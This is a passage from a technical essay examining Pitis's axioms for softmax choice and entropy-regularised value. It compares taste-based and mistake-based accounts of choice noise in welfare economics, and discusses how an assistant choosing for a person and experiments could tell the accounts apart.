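Pitis resolves the conflict by applying the independence axiom to lotteries over fixed plans, where only the environment is random, and using other axioms where the agent chooses.

| Axiom | What it requires | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility for chance | The agent ranks lotteries over fixed plans by their average value | Differences in value have a meaningful size |
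| Dynamic consistency | The agent's ranking of plans now agrees with its ranking after the next step | An action is worth its reward plus the discounted average value of what comes next |
| Policy IIA | The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values | With monotonicity, the softmax |
| Value IIA | The probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu loses without it | With monotonicity, the entropy bonus |
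| Monotonicity | Better actions are more probable, and improving an action never lowers the value of the menu | Rules out negative β and harmful options |

The first two axioms cover only fixed plans. Pitis therefore also assumes that the value of a gamble is still the average of its outcomes' values when those outcomes are situations in which the agent must choose.

The new step is the one from Value IIA to entropy. Write f(p) for the value that a menu loses when the agent can no longer take an action that it picks with probability p. A menu of two actions with values q₁ and q₂ has a value V that one can build up from either action:

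$$V = q_1 + f(\pi_2) = q_2 + f(\pi_1)$$

By the softmax, q₁ − q₂ equals (1/β) ln(π₁/π₂), so

$$f(\pi_1) - f(\pi_2) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}$$

With three actions, adding the second and then the third must give the same total as adding them in the opposite order. Pitis proves that only one function meets both conditions:

$$f(p) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1-p)$$

In the example with A and B, removing B lowers the menu's value by −ln 0.731, or 0.313, so the full menu is worth 1 + 0.313 = 1.313. Starting from B instead gives 0 − ln 0.269, which is also 1.313. For a menu of any size, this value is the soft value, or log-sum, from maximum-entropy control. It equals the average value plus entropy divided by β. The soft Bellman equation follows.

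The argument depends mostly on Value IIA, as Pitis acknowledges. Suppose ten equally dull dishes are worth no more than one. Removing one dish then loses no value, whether the agent picked it half the time from a menu of two or a tenth of the time from a menu of ten. The same loss would correspond to two different choice probabilities, which Value IIA forbids. Anyone who thinks extra dull dishes add nothing therefore has to reject the axiom, so it can't be used to persuade them otherwise.

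Softmax choice doesn't require Value IIA either. Pitis mentions a rule called mellowmax, which produces softmax choices but values a menu by the log of the average of exp(βq) instead of the log of the sum. A menu of ten dishes, each worth 0, then has a value of 0. Ortega and Braun's formula gives the same value when all options are equally likely by default.

Pitis acknowledges that his theorem doesn't explain why being able to choose is valuable, and he regards including that value as a decision for the agent's designer. The theorem also doesn't determine the size of β. The usual practical reasons for randomness, such as exploration and robustness, determine neither β nor the form of the bonus.

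His motivation is that an agent can still change course when it makes its own choice, but not when it receives the result of a lottery. This is a good reason to value options when new information might arrive, but the benefit should then depend on what the agent might learn. An agent that is certain that all ten dishes are worth 0 has nothing to learn, yet under the axioms the menu is still worth 2.30 when β = 1.

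### Tastes or mistakes

Economists have long faced the same question when they estimate how much people gain from a new train line or lose from a ban. If random shocks explain softmax choice, the benefit of a set of options depends on whether those shocks are part of what the person wants.

If the canteen's ten dishes all have a fixed value of 0, she chooses the one with the highest shock. At temperature 1, the highest of ten independent Gumbel shocks with mean zero averages ln 10, or about 2.30. If the shocks are real tastes, the dish she wants most today is on average 2.30 better for her than a dish picked at random. If the shocks are errors of judgement, her chosen dish only looks 2.30 better on average, and its actual value to her is still 0.

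For any menu, the two measures of welfare are

$$W_{\text{taste}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_i e^{\beta v_i}, \qquad W_{\text{mistake}} = \sum_i P(i)\, v_i$$

The difference between them is the entropy divided by β. In the taste account, this entropy bonus is therefore the average extra appeal that her choice has on the day she makes it.

*Identifying the Distribution of Welfare from Discrete Choice* (2023) takes the taste view. It treats the random terms as differences in preference that the economist can't observe, and uses them to work out who gains and who loses when prices change. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) takes the other view, modelling people who measure their own utility with error and choose the option that measures highest. It therefore calculates welfare from the actual utility of each option, weighted by how often people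 choose it.

The two views can imply opposite policies. Suppose a regulator considers banning B, leaving only A. Both views give the same choice probabilities before the ban. The ban makes the person 0.31 worse off if the shocks are tastes, because B is sometimes what she wants, but 0.27 better off if they are mistakes.

Improving an option can hurt someone who makes mistakes. At β = 1, a person choosing between options worth 2 and 0 gets 1.76 on average. If the worse option improves to 0.5, she picks it more often and her average falls to 1.73. This violates Pitis's axiom that improving an option never lowers the value of a menu, which seemed the least controversial of his axioms.

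*Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (2015) builds choice models from a welfare function whose slopes are the choice probabilities. The log-sum has this property, so if a person picks B 26.9% of the time, a small improvement in B raises the log-sum by 26.9% of that improvement. Pitis shows that requiring this property has the same effect as Value IIA, given his other assumptions. The property holds under the taste account, but under the mistake account it leaves out the harm from picking B more often when B improves.

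An economist can also work without a precise account of the noise. *Counterfactual and Welfare Analysis with an Approximate Model* (2020) interprets the gap between people's choices and the best ones as satisficing, and calculates upper and lower bounds on changes in welfare instead of a single figure.

The taste account doesn't always justify the 2.30. If the ten options are identical servings of the same soup, she can't have an independent reason to like each one, so choosing among them is worth no more to her than getting a single serving. The log-sum still gives 2.30 unless the analyst groups the servings together, as in nested logit.

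### What an assistant should do

The table compares three arrangements at temperature 1 for the earlier example of the assistant choosing between A and B. In this example, the assistant knows the fixed values but can't see the person's tastes on the day.

| Source of the noise | She chooses | The assistant always picks A | The assistant picks A 73.1% of the time, at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing tastes | 1.31 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
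| Mistakes | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Costly thinking or information | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| A liking for randomness itself | 1.31 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

If her tastes change, she does best by choosing for herself. An assistant that copies her probabilities earns her no entropy bonus, because its random choice of B is unlikely to fall on a day when she wants B. If she makes mistakes or choosing takes her effort, the assistant should pick A. Randomising is best for the assistant only in the case in the last row.

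Pitis's axioms don't support the randomising assistant either. The assistant's random choice is a lottery imposed on the person, and under his axioms such a lottery is worth its ordinary average. An assistant built on these axioms would value its own ability to choose, which isn't the same as valuing the person's.

### What evidence could separate the accounts

Choice frequencies from one menu can't distinguish the table's four rows, because each gives A a probability of 73.1%. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that, for any one set of prior beliefs, rational inattention with a suitable information cost can reproduce the choice probabilities of any model with additive random shocks.

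Changing what people know is more revealing. If clearly labelling each option with its value makes the randomness disappear, the noise probably came from missing information. Adding an option can also help identify the source of the randomness. In Matějka and McKay's model, a new option can make an existing one more popular by giving the person a reason to learn something that also favours the existing option. This can't happen in any random-shock model with fixed shocks, whether the shocks represent tastes or mistakes.

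A researcher can also ask people to choose their menu in advance. In *Dynamic Logit With Choice Aversion*, Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015) explain that a person in the standard model always wants more items on tomorrow's menu, because each adds another chance of a good shock and does no harm. They contrast this with limited attention, errors in carrying out a choice, and costly decisions, where extra items may be unwelcome. Their generalised model includes a parameter for choice aversion, and a choice-averse person removes items whose expected value falls below a threshold.

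In the two-option example, someone with changing tastes would pay up to 0.31 to keep B on tomorrow's menu. Someone who foresees her mistakes would pay up to 0.27 to remove it, and someone who foresees the effort of deciding would pay up to 0.38 to remove it. A request for a shorter menu is therefore evidence against the log-sum, but a request for a longer one is weaker evidence for it, because people may not foresee their mistakes.

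Changing tastes and a liking for randomness both make B worth keeping, so menu preferences can't distinguish them, but a lottery can. Before the person knows what she will want tomorrow, the researcher offers her either A for certain or a random draw that gives A 73.1% of the time and B otherwise. If her tastes change, she should take A, which is worth 1 to her, while the draw is worth 0.73. If she values randomness at one unit of reward per nat, she should take the draw, which is worth 1.31 to her.

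Response times can also help distinguish error from a liking for randomness. Ortega and Braun's searcher makes more draws when she has more time, so her choices should become more reliable. If someone picks A 73% of the time at a glance and 95% of the time after a minute's thought, much of the noise at a glance was probably error, because there is no obvious reason for a liking for randomness to fade within a minute. The opposite result would be harder to interpret, because a person may also use the extra time to work out what she wants that day.

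Finally, a researcher can ask people who picked B whether they want to swap. If the pick was a mistake, and they choose again with independent error, they would switch to A 73% of the time. If B was what they wanted that day, they would keep it. Cundy and Filan note that people often admit they chose badly, for instance because of weak willpower or poor foresight. These admissions are evidence that some of the noise is error, but regret is an imperfect measure of how much, because people may regret a sound choice that turned out badly or defend a poor one to appear consistent.
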